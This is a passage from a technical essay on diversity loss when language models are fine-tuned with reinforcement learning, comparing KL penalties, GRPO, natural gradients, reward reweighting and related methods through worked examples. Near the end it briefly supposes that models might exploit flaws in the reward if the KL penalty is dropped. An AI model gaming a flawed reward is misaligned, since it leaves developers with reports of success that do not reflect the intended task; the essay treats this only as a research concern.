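Korbak and colleagues rewrite reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in the same way, adding a term that also favours texts that were likely under the base model. They are reluctant to call the result reinforcement learning. In the forum version, they point out that the reward now changes whenever the policy does, unlike an ordinary reward. In their view, this training works because it moves the model towards a chosen target distribution, and it happens to count as reward maximisation for one particular choice of reward. Korbak goes further in his thesis, arguing that reinforcement learning from human feedback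 is a special case of such distribution matching, which is strictly more general.

### Whether collapse is a kind of misspecification

Much of the forum dispute is about what can count as a reward. If a reward is a fixed score for each output, Korbak and colleagues are right. The scores can rank every output exactly as people would, and maximising them still removes the variety people want. Nothing is misspecified in the usual sense, because no output has the wrong score or rank.

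If a reward may also score groups of outputs, or depend on the policy, the critics can reasonably argue that collapse is a case of misspecification. A designer who wanted ten different answers but scored each one separately left part of the goal out of the reward. The paper's own Bayesian account comes close to this view. It separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and describes a target that fails to capture people's preferences as a misspecified model. The target for plain expected reward gives x* probability 1, so if people want variety, the target is misspecified.

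The narrower definition is more useful for finding faults. If a scorer gives Sydney a higher score than Paris, someone can find and correct the error by checking individual outputs against human judgement. The same check on the teacher's quiz would find ten correct scores. Collecting more ratings of single answers would make those scores more precise, but the optimum would still be Paris every time. The designer first has to decide whether variety is wanted, which it probably isn't for a maze. If it is, the designer has to change what the reward applies to or how it depends on the policy.

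## A reward that many different outputs satisfy

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman trained GPT-2 to write texts containing particular words. One was "Paris", which appeared in about one in 2,000 of GPT-2's texts before this training. A text scored 1 if it contained the word and 0 if it didn't, so repeating the word added nothing. Korbak and colleagues reprint samples from the model trained on this reward alone, and describe a very low-entropy policy that mentions Paris as often as possible.

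In both thought experiments, one output scored higher than all the others. Here, countless sentences share the highest score, but the model's outputs still lost their variety.

"Paris" was one of 17 tasks. Nine asked for a single word, four for any word from a list on a topic such as politics, and four for a text that a classifier would give a label such as "very positive". Khalifa and colleagues compared four ways of training on each task, and their samples from the "very positive" task show how differently these turned out:

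| Training method | What it aims for | Samples on the "very positive" task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | The 0/1 score | Garbled praise, such as "High quality performance high quality performance product" |
| Reinforcement learning with a weighted score | The 0/1 score times the text's probability under GPT-2 | One sentence, 10,000 times out of 10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | The 0/1 score minus a charge for moving away from GPT-2 | Two sentences, 4,418 and 3,560 times out of 10,000 |
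| Distribution matching (their own method) | GPT-2 conditioned on a score of 1 | Ordinary sentences, each appearing once |

Averaged over all 17 tasks, plain reinforcement learning reached the maximum score very early and moved far from GPT-2. Its texts repeated words and overlapped heavily with each other. The garbled samples in the paper each appeared only once in 10,000, so counting exact duplicates would not have revealed the problem. Distribution matching had the best diversity overall, although some of its texts still failed the condition after 30,000 training steps.

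The argument from the first thought experiment explains the second row of the table well. According to a footnote in the paper, many texts can earn a 0/1 score of 1, but usually only one text has the highest score when the score also depends on GPT-2's probability. The argument doesn't explain the first row, where no text was better than the rest.

A reward for mentioning "Paris" at least once can lead a model to mention it many times. Suppose a model writes "Paris" at each of 20 positions with probability q, regardless of what it has already written. The chance of at least one mention is 1 − (1 − q)^20. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.3 raises that chance from 88% to 99.9% and the average number of mentions from two to six. Every increase in q raises the expected score a little, so training keeps increasing it. A real language model conditions on its earlier output and could learn to stop after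 one mention, but making "Paris" more likely everywhere may be easier to learn.

The reward in this experiment was also misspecified, even by the narrow definition. The researchers also wanted fluent text, but the reward gave "Paris Paris Paris" the same score as a good sentence. This flaw explains the garbling at least as well as distribution collapse does, so the experiment is not a clean example of collapse. Separating the two causes requires a reward that gives 1 only to good outputs.

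### Many optima instead of one

If the checker gives 1 to Paris, Rome and Oslo and 0 to Sydney, the right answers tie, so every policy that never outputs Sydney is optimal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the objective as completely flat over this set of policies. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the same point and conclude that the objective does not distinguish a collapsed policy from a varied one. Korbak and colleagues mention ties only to say that all the probability would go to the tied outputs.

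The optimal policies do differ in how far they are from the base model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance as the average of log(π(x)/base(x)) over the new policy's outputs:

| Policy | Paris | Rome | Oslo | Expected reward | KL from the base model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtered | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.223 |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.436 |
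| Paris only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Oslo only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.303 |

The filtered distribution is the base model with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. Dymetman shows that it is always the closest fully correct policy to the base model, and treats it as the natural target. (A KL penalty breaks the tie in its favour, at least in principle.)

Lochab and colleagues prefer the uniform policy because it succeeds most often if some right answers stop working. If an adversary can disable one capital, the uniform policy still succeeds two-thirds of the time, compared with 37.5% for the filtered policy and 0% for the Paris-only policy.

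Either target is reasonable when the task is to name a capital. But if any text containing the word "Paris" earns the reward, a uniform distribution over those texts would be terrible, since nearly all of them are gibberish. The uniform target makes sense only when the alternatives are meaningful, as in the analysis by Lochab and colleagues, which defines an answer as a cluster of solutions that share a reasoning strategy.

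So a 0/1 reward permits collapse without requiring it. If a model trained on one collapses, the cause must be in the optimisation.

### How a small lead grows

In the capitals example, a group of eight rollouts from the base model contains, on average, 4 answers of Paris, 1.6 of Rome and 0.8 of Oslo. GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same credit, so Paris gets five times as much credit as Oslo because it appears five times as often. Its parameter therefore rises the most, which makes Paris more common and the next group even more lopsided.

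Lochab and colleagues build their explanation of collapse on this loop. For two right answers i and j, they derive

expected change in log(π(i)/π(j)) = η A K (π(i) − π(j))

where η is the learning rate, K is the number of rollouts in a group and A is the credit for each right rollout. The more probable answer pulls ahead, and a larger gap makes the next change larger.

In the last stage, some correct answers disappear from training. An answer with probability well below 1/K is missing from most groups of K rollouts, and its probability tends to fall whenever it is missing. Lochab and colleagues call this irreversible, which is a slight overstatement, because with eight rollouts per group, an answer with probability 0.01 still appears in about one of every 13 groups.

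The loop can start without an initial lead, because sampling creates one. If three correct answers are equally likely, nine correct rollouts will split evenly among them only 8.5% of the time, and eight can't split evenly at all.

They tested this on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them right, for which they could track every probability exactly. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using five random seeds for each of three starting points:

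| Starting ratio of the right answers | Runs that collapsed | Which answer won |
|---|---:|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 5 of 5 | The most probable one, every time |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 5 of 5 | The most probable one, every time |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 5 of 5 | One answer in three runs, the others in one run each |

After the collapse, the other right answers still had some probability. With the 4:2:1 start, the final entropy among the right answers was about 16% of its maximum, which corresponds to one answer having roughly 96% of their combined probability. With the milder imbalance, the entropy was 32% of its maximum, which corresponds to roughly 90% on one answer.

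This is much cleaner evidence than the Paris experiment because the reward here was exactly right and, in the last row, no right answer started out more likely than the others. Exploration failure still contributes, because answers that become rare stop appearing in the samples, but in this case it follows after probability has begun to concentrate.

The theory compares GRPO to a Pólya urn, where someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The analogy is helpful, but the urn does not collapse. If it starts with one red ball and one blue ball, red's share settles at a random level, with every level between 0 and 1 equally likely, and its expected share stays at one half. Drawing the common colour more often is therefore not enough for one colour to take over. The toy policy differs because a more probable answer is not only sampled more often, but its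 probability also grows by a larger percentage.

The toy example also differs greatly from language model training. Lochab and colleagues trained two small DeepSeek models on mathematics, going through the problems twice with eight rollouts each time. Each problem therefore got only 16 attempts, far too few for 300 rounds of amplification on one question. If the same loop operates in such a run, it probably works through strategies that many problems share.

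### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sampling noise explains which answer wins from an equal start, but it isn't the only force at work. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the noise and study exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy in continuous time. They prove that for any two outcomes i and j,

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

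where p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its advantage, the difference between its reward and the current average reward.

They reason that some outcome will have the largest product of probability and advantage, p·a, so the ratio of its probability to every other outcome's will grow exponentially. As the outcome becomes more probable, its product increases "even if the advantage stays constant", so the ratio grows even faster. They conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable, even when the rewards are equal.

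The equation is right, but the exponential growth doesn't follow from it. A positive rate of change isn't necessarily a constant one, and the advantage can't stay constant here. In the capitals example, every right answer has reward 1 and the average reward is 1 − w, where w is the probability of Sydney. The advantage of every right answer is therefore w, and for two right answers the equation becomes

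d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = w (p_i − p_j)

The push towards the more common answer is proportional to the remaining errors. As the model stops saying Sydney, the push fades.

How fast it fades depends on w. Writing S for the sum of the squared probabilities of the right answers, the same gradient gives

dw/dt = −w² [(1 − w)² + S]

Once w is small, it shrinks roughly as 1/((1 + S)t), so the log ratio grows at a rate of about

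(p_i − p_j) / ((1 + S) t)

The factor (p_i − p_j)/(1 + S) is at most 1/2, because S ≥ p_i² and 2p_i ≤ 1 + p_i². The log ratio therefore eventually grows no faster than ½ log t, so the ratio grows at most like the square root of time.

Solving the equations for the capitals example gives these values (one unit of time is about one update at a learning rate of 1, or a hundred at 0.01):

| Time | Sydney | Paris | Rome | Oslo | Paris-to-Rome ratio |
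|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 2.5 |
| 62 | 0.01 | 0.836 | 0.110 | 0.045 | 7.6 |
| 555 | 0.001 | 0.939 | 0.043 | 0.017 | 21.8 |
| 5,200 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 66.7 |

If the log ratio had kept its initial growth rate of 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.06, the ratio would have passed 100 by time 62 and 10^14 by time 555.

"Inevitable" is more accurate than "exponential". The push towards Paris never reaches zero, and the logarithm of t grows without limit, so training with exact gradients forever would converge on Paris alone, provided Paris started as the most likely answer. If Paris, Rome and Oslo started out equally likely, they would stay that way under exact gradients, and only sampling noise could separate them.

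The square-root law is also the mild case, because it assumes a single wrong answer. Suppose the base model's 20% error rate were split evenly among twenty wrong answers, each with probability 0.01. By the time the total error rate fell to 1%, Paris would have a probability of 0.962, compared with 0.836 when Sydney was the only error. The exact gradient changes a rare output's parameter slowly, so many small errors take longer to remove than one large one, and the probabilities of the right answers diverge further in the meantime. With n wrong answers, the ratio eventually grows like t^(n/(n+1)), which is nearly linear for large n. Language models can be wrong in an enormous number of ways, so the qualitative warning from Sinha and colleagues still holds, although the rate they give does not.

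GRPO changes the timing a little. In the version that Lochab and colleagues analyse, it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes updates larger when errors are rare. With very large groups, this moves the model faster along the path in the table but doesn't change the path. With ordinary groups, training slows down again near the end because a group with no errors gives no update. In their formula, the gap also grows more slowly near the end if the credit A depends on the error rate, as it does in GRPO.

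### Same objective, different update

The pull towards Paris comes from the factor p_i in the exact gradient, which makes the parameters of common answers move faster. This factor depends on how the update measures step size. Ordinary gradient ascent uses the distance the parameters move, while the *natural gradient* uses the change in the output distribution, measured by the KL divergence for small steps.

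The conversion uses the Fisher matrix F, which for a softmax policy has p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere. The natural gradient is a direction v that satisfies Fv = ∇J. Multiplying F by any v gives

(Fv)_i = p_i (v_i − Σ p_k v_k)

The ordinary gradient is p_i(r_i − J), so v_i = r_i − J is a solution. The factor p_i has gone, and the ratio of two answers now follows

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j

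For two right answers, the right-hand side is zero, so Paris stays 2.5 times as probable as Rome and five times as probable as Oslo throughout training. The odds of Sydney shrink exponentially. Training ends with probabilities of 0.625 for Paris, 0.25 for Rome and 0.125 for Oslo, which is the filtered distribution.

Both methods maximise the same objective from the same starting point, and both use the exact reward for every output. One ends up producing only Paris, while the other keeps all three capitals in their original proportions. So when rewards are tied, perfect information about the objective doesn't determine whether a model collapses.

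The natural gradient does not prevent collapse in general. If Paris scores 1.0 and Rome scores 0.9, the ratio of Paris's probability to Rome's grows as exp(0.1t), so the model collapses exponentially. The abstract by Sinha and colleagues describes this behaviour, with a log ratio that evolves linearly in the reward difference, but their theorem describes the ordinary gradient. The paper's argument conflates exponential divergence, which happens under the natural gradient when rewards differ, with drift between equally good answers, which happens under the ordinary gradient.

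The ratios are also preserved only when the updates are exact. If the updates were estimated from a sampled group of answers, an answer missing from the group would get no credit of its own, so the ratios would drift randomly. Neither calculation describes a real language model precisely, because its parameters affect many outputs at once.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) makes the more optimistic argument that reinforcement learning is biased towards solutions near the base model. In the capitals example, exact natural-gradient training reaches the nearest solution, at a KL divergence of 0.223 from the base model. Ordinary gradient training moves towards answering only Paris, at 0.693. That is closer than answering only Rome (1.609) or only Oslo (2.303), so ordinary training shows some preference for staying near the base model, but it ends up about three times as far away as the nearest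 solution.

Stopping early makes the difference smaller. When the error rate reaches 1%, the policy trained with the ordinary gradient is 0.297 from the base model, while the nearest policy with that error rate is 0.181 away. A model can therefore stay fairly close to its starting point while losing much of its variety, because it collapses onto the answer that the base model already preferred.

### Giving rare right answers more credit

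If common answers gain too much because they appear more often, one remedy is to divide the reward for an answer by its probability, which Sinha and colleagues call inverse probability scaling. Their version for GRPO estimates the probability from the answer's share of the group. In a group with four answers of Paris, two of Rome and two of Sydney, each Paris gets 1/0.5 = 2, each Rome gets 1/0.25 = 4, and each Sydney gets 0. The average is 2, so the update favours Rome, disfavours Sydney, and neither favours nor disfavours Paris.

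With exact probabilities, training converges to a policy in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. If rewards are 0 or 1, this policy is uniform over the right answers. On average, the update is the same as it would be when training on uniform samples without importance weights, so here too adding 1 to every score would give Sydney a nonzero probability again.

The most useful experiment for telling collapse from exploration failure used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model trained with GRPO, even with an entropy bonus, reached both destinations early in training but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time. Some imbalance was expected, since random wandering is likely to reach the destination with more paths more often, but the final imbalance was far larger than the initial one, even though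 the model had already found the second destination. With scaled rewards, the model kept visiting both at comparable rates, although it still settled on a few paths to each.

They also fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google, on puzzles with several valid answers and a complete list of them. Recovery is the percentage of valid answers that the trained model produced:

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with scaled rewards |
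|---|---:|---:|
| Causal graphs that fit the observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas that fit the data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, and the 0/1 reward was correct by construction, but their size depends on the settings. On the causal puzzle, recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and a limit on the scaling, with no smooth pattern. The main result is the best of the 15, though every combination did better than plain GRPO.

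Lochab and colleagues adjust the credit more gently. They keep the total credit for right rollouts the same as in GRPO but shift some of it towards those that are less probable under the model. With the setting from their main experiments, Paris would get 62% of the credit for right answers in the group above and Rome 38%, compared with 67% and 33% under GRPO.

They tested this on five sets of mathematics problems:

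| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, adjusted | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The smallest model gained coverage but lost two points of single-attempt accuracy. The correct solutions also became more varied. On average, the share of a correct solution's mathematical expressions that didn't appear in the others rose from 0.182 to 0.215. An entropy bonus lowered this share to 0.154, so adding randomness in general didn't make the correct solutions more varied.

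The toy policy suggests a reason, since a larger entropy bonus kept the three right answers in balance but also put more probability on wrong ones. The exact optimum gives every output some probability even when the bonus is small, so Lochab and colleagues are mistaken in claiming that a small enough bonus has an optimum with no wrong answers. With a small bonus, the probability of a single wrong answer is negligible, but a language model has a vast number of possible wrong answers, and their total probability could matter.

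Giving more credit to improbable solutions can also reward rambling or clumsy writing. The probability of a text falls with its length, and clumsy writing is less probable than good writing. A correct solution may be improbable because it uses a different method or because it rambles. Both kinds get the extra credit, and a checker that looks only at the final answer doesn't separate them.

Neither method fixes exploration failure, because an answer missing from the group, like Oslo in the example, gets no credit no matter how large its weight would have been.

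## Training with a penalty for leaving the base model

Extra credit for rare right answers changes how training weighs its samples. An older and much more common remedy changes the objective itself, by charging the policy for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

J − β KL(π‖base)

where the coefficient β sets the price of each unit of KL divergence. With β = 0 this is plain expected reward, which doesn't distinguish between fully correct policies when rewards tie.

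The new objective has an exact optimum. Written as a single average over the policy's outputs, it is

Σ π(x) [r(x) − β log(π(x)/base(x))]

Now take the base model, multiply each output's probability by exp(r(x)/β), and divide by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the tilted distribution:

tilted(x) = base(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π‖tilted)

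The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the policy and the tilted distribution. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum.

Suppose the checker in the capitals example gives 1 to every true capital and 0 to Sydney. The optimal policy outputs Sydney 8.4% of the time at β = 1, 3.3% at β = 0.5, and about once in 88,000 answers at β = 0.1. Paris, Rome and Oslo stay in the ratio 5 : 2 : 1 at every β, because tilting multiplies all three probabilities by the same factor. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the filtered distribution, which is 0.625 for Paris, 0.25 for Rome and 0.125 for Oslo. Dymetman proves that this convergence to the filtered distribution happens for any 0/1 reward.

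On paper, then, the penalty does something that perfect exploration could not, since it makes a spread-out policy the unique optimum.

### The base model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes's rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. The base model's odds of naming a true capital are 4 to 1. At β = 1, the evidence multiplies those odds by e, raising them to 10.9 to 1.

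"Evidence" is a slightly strained word here because it refers to an assumption, rather than an observation, that the policy is optimal for the reward. β sets how strongly to hold that assumption. Bayes's rule doesn't determine β, and according to the paper, the Bayesian perspective gives limited guidance on such choices.

The reading is more useful for separating the choice of a target distribution from the method used to approximate it. Training is only one such method. A developer can also produce the filtered distribution by sampling from the base model and discarding wrong answers. On average, this takes 1.25 samples per correct answer in the capitals example, but a thousand for a question that the base model gets right once in a thousand attempts.

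Korbak and colleagues also make what they call a double dissociation argument. Maximising reward without a KL term leads to degeneration, while the distribution-matching method of Khalifa and colleagues, which minimises a divergence but is not reinforcement learning, works well. Korbak and colleagues conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

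The first half is well supported, but the second needs a qualification. In the "very positive" experiment described earlier, two sentences made up about 80% of the samples after training with a KL penalty. The output degenerated even though, by the paper's own equation, this training was divergence minimisation. Training missed the exact optimum, which would be varied because tilting multiplies the probability of every positive sentence by the same factor and so can't single out two of them.

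A model trained with this penalty can lose variety because its target is narrow or because training doesn't reach the target. Two papers from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference disagree about which is the cause.

### A target that is itself narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. Z cancels when one tilted probability is divided by another, which leaves

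log(tilted(x)/tilted(y)) = log(base(x)/base(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β

If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so changing β cannot make the rarer one more probable relative to the other. Paris stays 2.5 times as probable as Rome.

If the rewards differ, the outcome depends heavily on β. Let Rome score 1.1 while Paris and Oslo still score 1.0:

| β | Paris | Rome | Oslo | Sydney | Rome-to-Paris ratio |
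|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.247 | 0.112 | 0.082 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.475 | 0.087 | 0.00001 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.00002 | almost 0 | 8,811 |

At β = 0.1, the extra reward roughly cancels the base model's preference for Paris. At β = 0.01, the model answers Rome almost every time, although Paris is nearly as good. Developers often set β even lower. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with β = 0.001, according to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). At that setting, if the base model finds two answers equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one about 10^43 times as probable as the other.

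GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a policy over 100 tokens with two good regions, one scoring 0.75 and the other, less likely under the base model, scoring 1.0. The formula predicted that the two regions would be equally probable at β = 0.132. The trained policy switched from the first region to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

A common suggestion is to reverse the penalty and charge for KL(base‖π), the forward KL, which grows without limit as the policy abandons something the base model says. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the shape of the optimum to

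β base(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards still leave Paris and Rome at 2.5 to 1. With the extra 0.1 for Rome, the formula gives Rome 54% and Paris 37% at β = 0.1, and Rome 94% and Paris 5% at β = 0.01. The ratio at the smaller β is about 19 to 1, far below 8,811 to 1, because it grows roughly like 1/β and not exponentially. The forward penalty is thus much gentler than the usual one, but a small enough β still concentrates the optimum on Rome.

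*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same tilted formula but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its proof that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse rests on the optimum giving every action a nonzero probability. The mathematics is correct, but by that standard the last row of the table is not collapsed, even though a user would have to ask roughly 9,000 times to see Paris once.

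### Rewriting the reward to widen the target

The same formula suggests a repair. If a rare good answer needs a slightly higher reward to catch up with a common one, training can add exactly that much. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method MARA, for mode anchored reward augmentation. It takes all the sampled answers that score above some threshold and picks the one that the base model finds most probable as the anchor, z. Every other answer x above the threshold then gets the reward

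r(z) + β log(base(z)/base(x))

With the 0/1 checker and β = 0.1, Paris is the anchor and keeps its score of 1, while Rome gets 1.092 and Oslo 1.161. These bonuses cancel the base model's preferences, so the optimum of the ordinary penalised objective gives each capital a probability of one third. If Rome's original score had been 1.1, MARA would still have replaced it with 1.092, so the method removes any difference in quality between answers above the threshold.

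In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, so the correct result was an even split. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, across a range of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often.

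The result supports MARA but fits poorly with the theory behind it. The two answers earned equal rewards, so the exact optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the base model hardly ever produced 2, a run that produces only 1 has missed that optimum. The runs that settled on 2 fit the theory even less well, because the optimum never favours the answer that is less likely under the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse as a natural consequence of correctly solving the problem, and in the version published in 2026 they add that the objective induces it regardless of the optimisation algorithm. In this experiment, the drift between equally good answers described in the previous section explains the outcome better.

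With 0/1 rewards, tilting the base model's distribution toward higher reward raises the chance of a right answer on every question the base model can sometimes solve. A model that matched this target exactly would therefore have a higher pass@k than the base model at every k. When a trained model's pass@k is lower than the base model's at large k, a narrow target can't be the reason, at least on questions it was trained on.

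The narrow-target explanation fits graded rewards, such as a chat reward model's scores, much better. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each of a set of creative prompts. The base model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer on average, GRPO 3.96, MARA 4.14, and MARA with the forward penalty 4.62. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the last gain looks substantial. MARA also scored better on a second reward model that training had not used, but its answers differed in meaning no more, on average, than GRPO's.

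In a third test, a model that designs drug molecules had 10,000 reward evaluations to find good candidates. MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on a stricter one. With a different hyperparameter setting, the unmodified method found more on the stricter task, 5,544 compared with 5,353 for MARA. These effects are modest, and in several comparisons the spread between runs is as large as the gain.

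### A network that cannot represent its target

Dymetman accepts the tilted distribution as a target and asks what happens when the network can't represent it. He calls this model misspecification. It has nothing to do with reward misspecification: the checker marks every output correctly, and the fault lies in what the network is able to express. (Korbak and colleagues use almost the same phrase for a badly chosen target, which is a different fault again.)

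A language model generates text from left to right. To sample from the filtered distribution, it would have to estimate at each token how likely every possible continuation is to end in a right answer. Memorising one right answer is far easier, since the model only has to learn the next token of a single text. So the nearly error-free policies that a real network can represent tend to be narrow.

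A small β then works in their favour. Dymetman's example has five outputs with base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which the first three are right. The filtered distribution is 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose that it is out of reach and that training can choose between two policies:

| Policy | Probabilities of the right outputs | Errors | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
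| Broad | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335 | 7% | 0.44 |
| Narrow | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 2% | 1.22 |

The narrow policy earns 0.05 more reward than the broad policy, a gain of five points of accuracy, but its KL is 0.78 higher. When β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064, the narrow policy has the higher penalised reward, even though the broad policy is much closer to the filtered distribution.

Common settings are well inside this region. By Dymetman's formulas, if the base model is right 10% of the time, β = 0.23 gives a target that is right 90% of the time. If the base model is right only once in a million attempts, β = 0.06 is still enough to reach 90%. Implementations scale rewards and penalties differently, so the comparison with β = 0.001 is rough, but 0.001 is far below both values.

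He then built a model small enough for exact calculation. It writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its last token equals its first. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained policy is restricted so that its choice of last token can depend only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous token. It put 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1, and 99.6% at β = 0.01. The filtered distribution would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, which the trained policy almost never produced.

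Dymetman attributes all of these results to his mechanism, but it explains only the fall from nine sequences to three. A policy with this handicap can produce at most three sequences without making errors, because each middle token must lead to one fixed last token. Near-perfect accuracy therefore requires the fall to three. It doesn't require the further fall to one, because a policy that writes 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions also makes no errors. That policy is closer to the base model than one that writes only 000, so the penalised objective ranks it higher at every β, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

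One of Dymetman's checks supports this. When he removed the handicap, so that the policy could represent the filtered distribution exactly, the policy still collapsed when trained at small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so the path of training matters even with exact gradients and no limits on the network.

He also found the handicapped policy closest to the filtered distribution as measured by forward KL. It keeps much more variety, but it is right only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model. For this network, broad coverage conflicts with high accuracy, and changing the objective only chooses another point on the trade-off.

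### Which distribution counts as healthy

These disputes are partly about what a good result would look like. With scores of 1.0 for Paris and Oslo and 1.1 for Rome, the candidate targets are:

| Target | Paris | Rome | Oslo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtered | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.475 | 0.087 |
| Uniform over right answers | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Proportional to reward | 0.323 | 0.355 | 0.323 |

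The choice of standard matters more when the base model strongly favors one correct answer. Suppose it outputs Paris with probability 0.79, Rome with 0.009, Oslo with 0.001, and Sydney, the only wrong answer, with 0.2. Filtering out Sydney raises the probability of Paris to 0.9875. If the filtered distribution is the standard, a trained model that matches it has nothing wrong with it, because training removed the errors and kept the relative probabilities of the correct answers. By GX-Chen and colleagues' definition, the same model has collapsed, because they count a distribution as healthy only if *all* high-reward outputs have high probability.

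Their standard suits the teacher who wants a varied quiz. It also suits a search for molecules, where there is no special reason to follow the base model's probabilities. The filtered distribution suits open-ended text, because the base model's probabilities keep the output fluent.

Sinha and colleagues, who prefer the proportional target, would keep a KL penalty for this purpose. They think that when training maximises expected reward, the penalty only opposes the pull towards collapse, and so needs careful tuning. When rewards are divided by their probabilities, the penalty can instead blend the proportional target with the base model. *SAGE* also keeps the penalty but measures distance from a reshaped distribution that gives more weight to underrepresented lines of reasoning. It argues against dropping the penalty because models might then exploit flaws in the reward.

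Whether a model has collapsed therefore depends on what it is compared with. Almost anyone would count it as a loss if the model's correct answers became less diverse than the base model's, but failing to even out the base model's preferences is a loss only to people who wanted them evened out.

### Training towards the filtered distribution

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), the other ICLR paper, takes the filtered distribution as its target. It argues that diversity is lost because of the divergence used to approach that target, not because of the target itself.

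The two directions of KL penalise different mistakes. Reverse KL, KL(π‖target), averages over the policy's outputs. Measured against the filtered distribution, it is 0.47 for a model that only answers Paris, but infinite for one that answers Sydney once in a million times, because the filtered distribution gives Sydney zero probability. Forward KL, KL(target‖π), averages over the target's outputs, so it is infinite for the Paris-only model and tiny for the one that occasionally answers Sydney. Ordinary language models give every text some probability, so their reverse KL from the filtered distribution is always infinite. KL-penalised training therefore can't use the filtered distribution as its target and can only use a tilted one.

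(Minimising the forward KL to a target is not the same as the forward *penalty* discussed above. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that reward minus a forward penalty does not, in general, amount to minimising forward KL to any fixed target.)

Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences with a dial, α, that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Their method, α-DPG, samples from the current policy and gives each output the reward

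(filtered(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1

with a cap of 10 to limit noise. Suppose the capitals model has drifted towards Paris during training. The rewards are then:

| Answer | Current probability | Filtered | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.625 | −0.22 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.250 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Oslo | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
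| Sydney | 0.05 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At α = 0.999, all right answers earn nearly the same reward, as they do under a plain 0/1 reward, so Paris's share can keep growing. At low α, the update raises the probabilities of Rome and Oslo until they regain their original share. This resembles the extra credit for rare answers in the previous section, except that an answer earns it only when it is rarer than it was in the base model.

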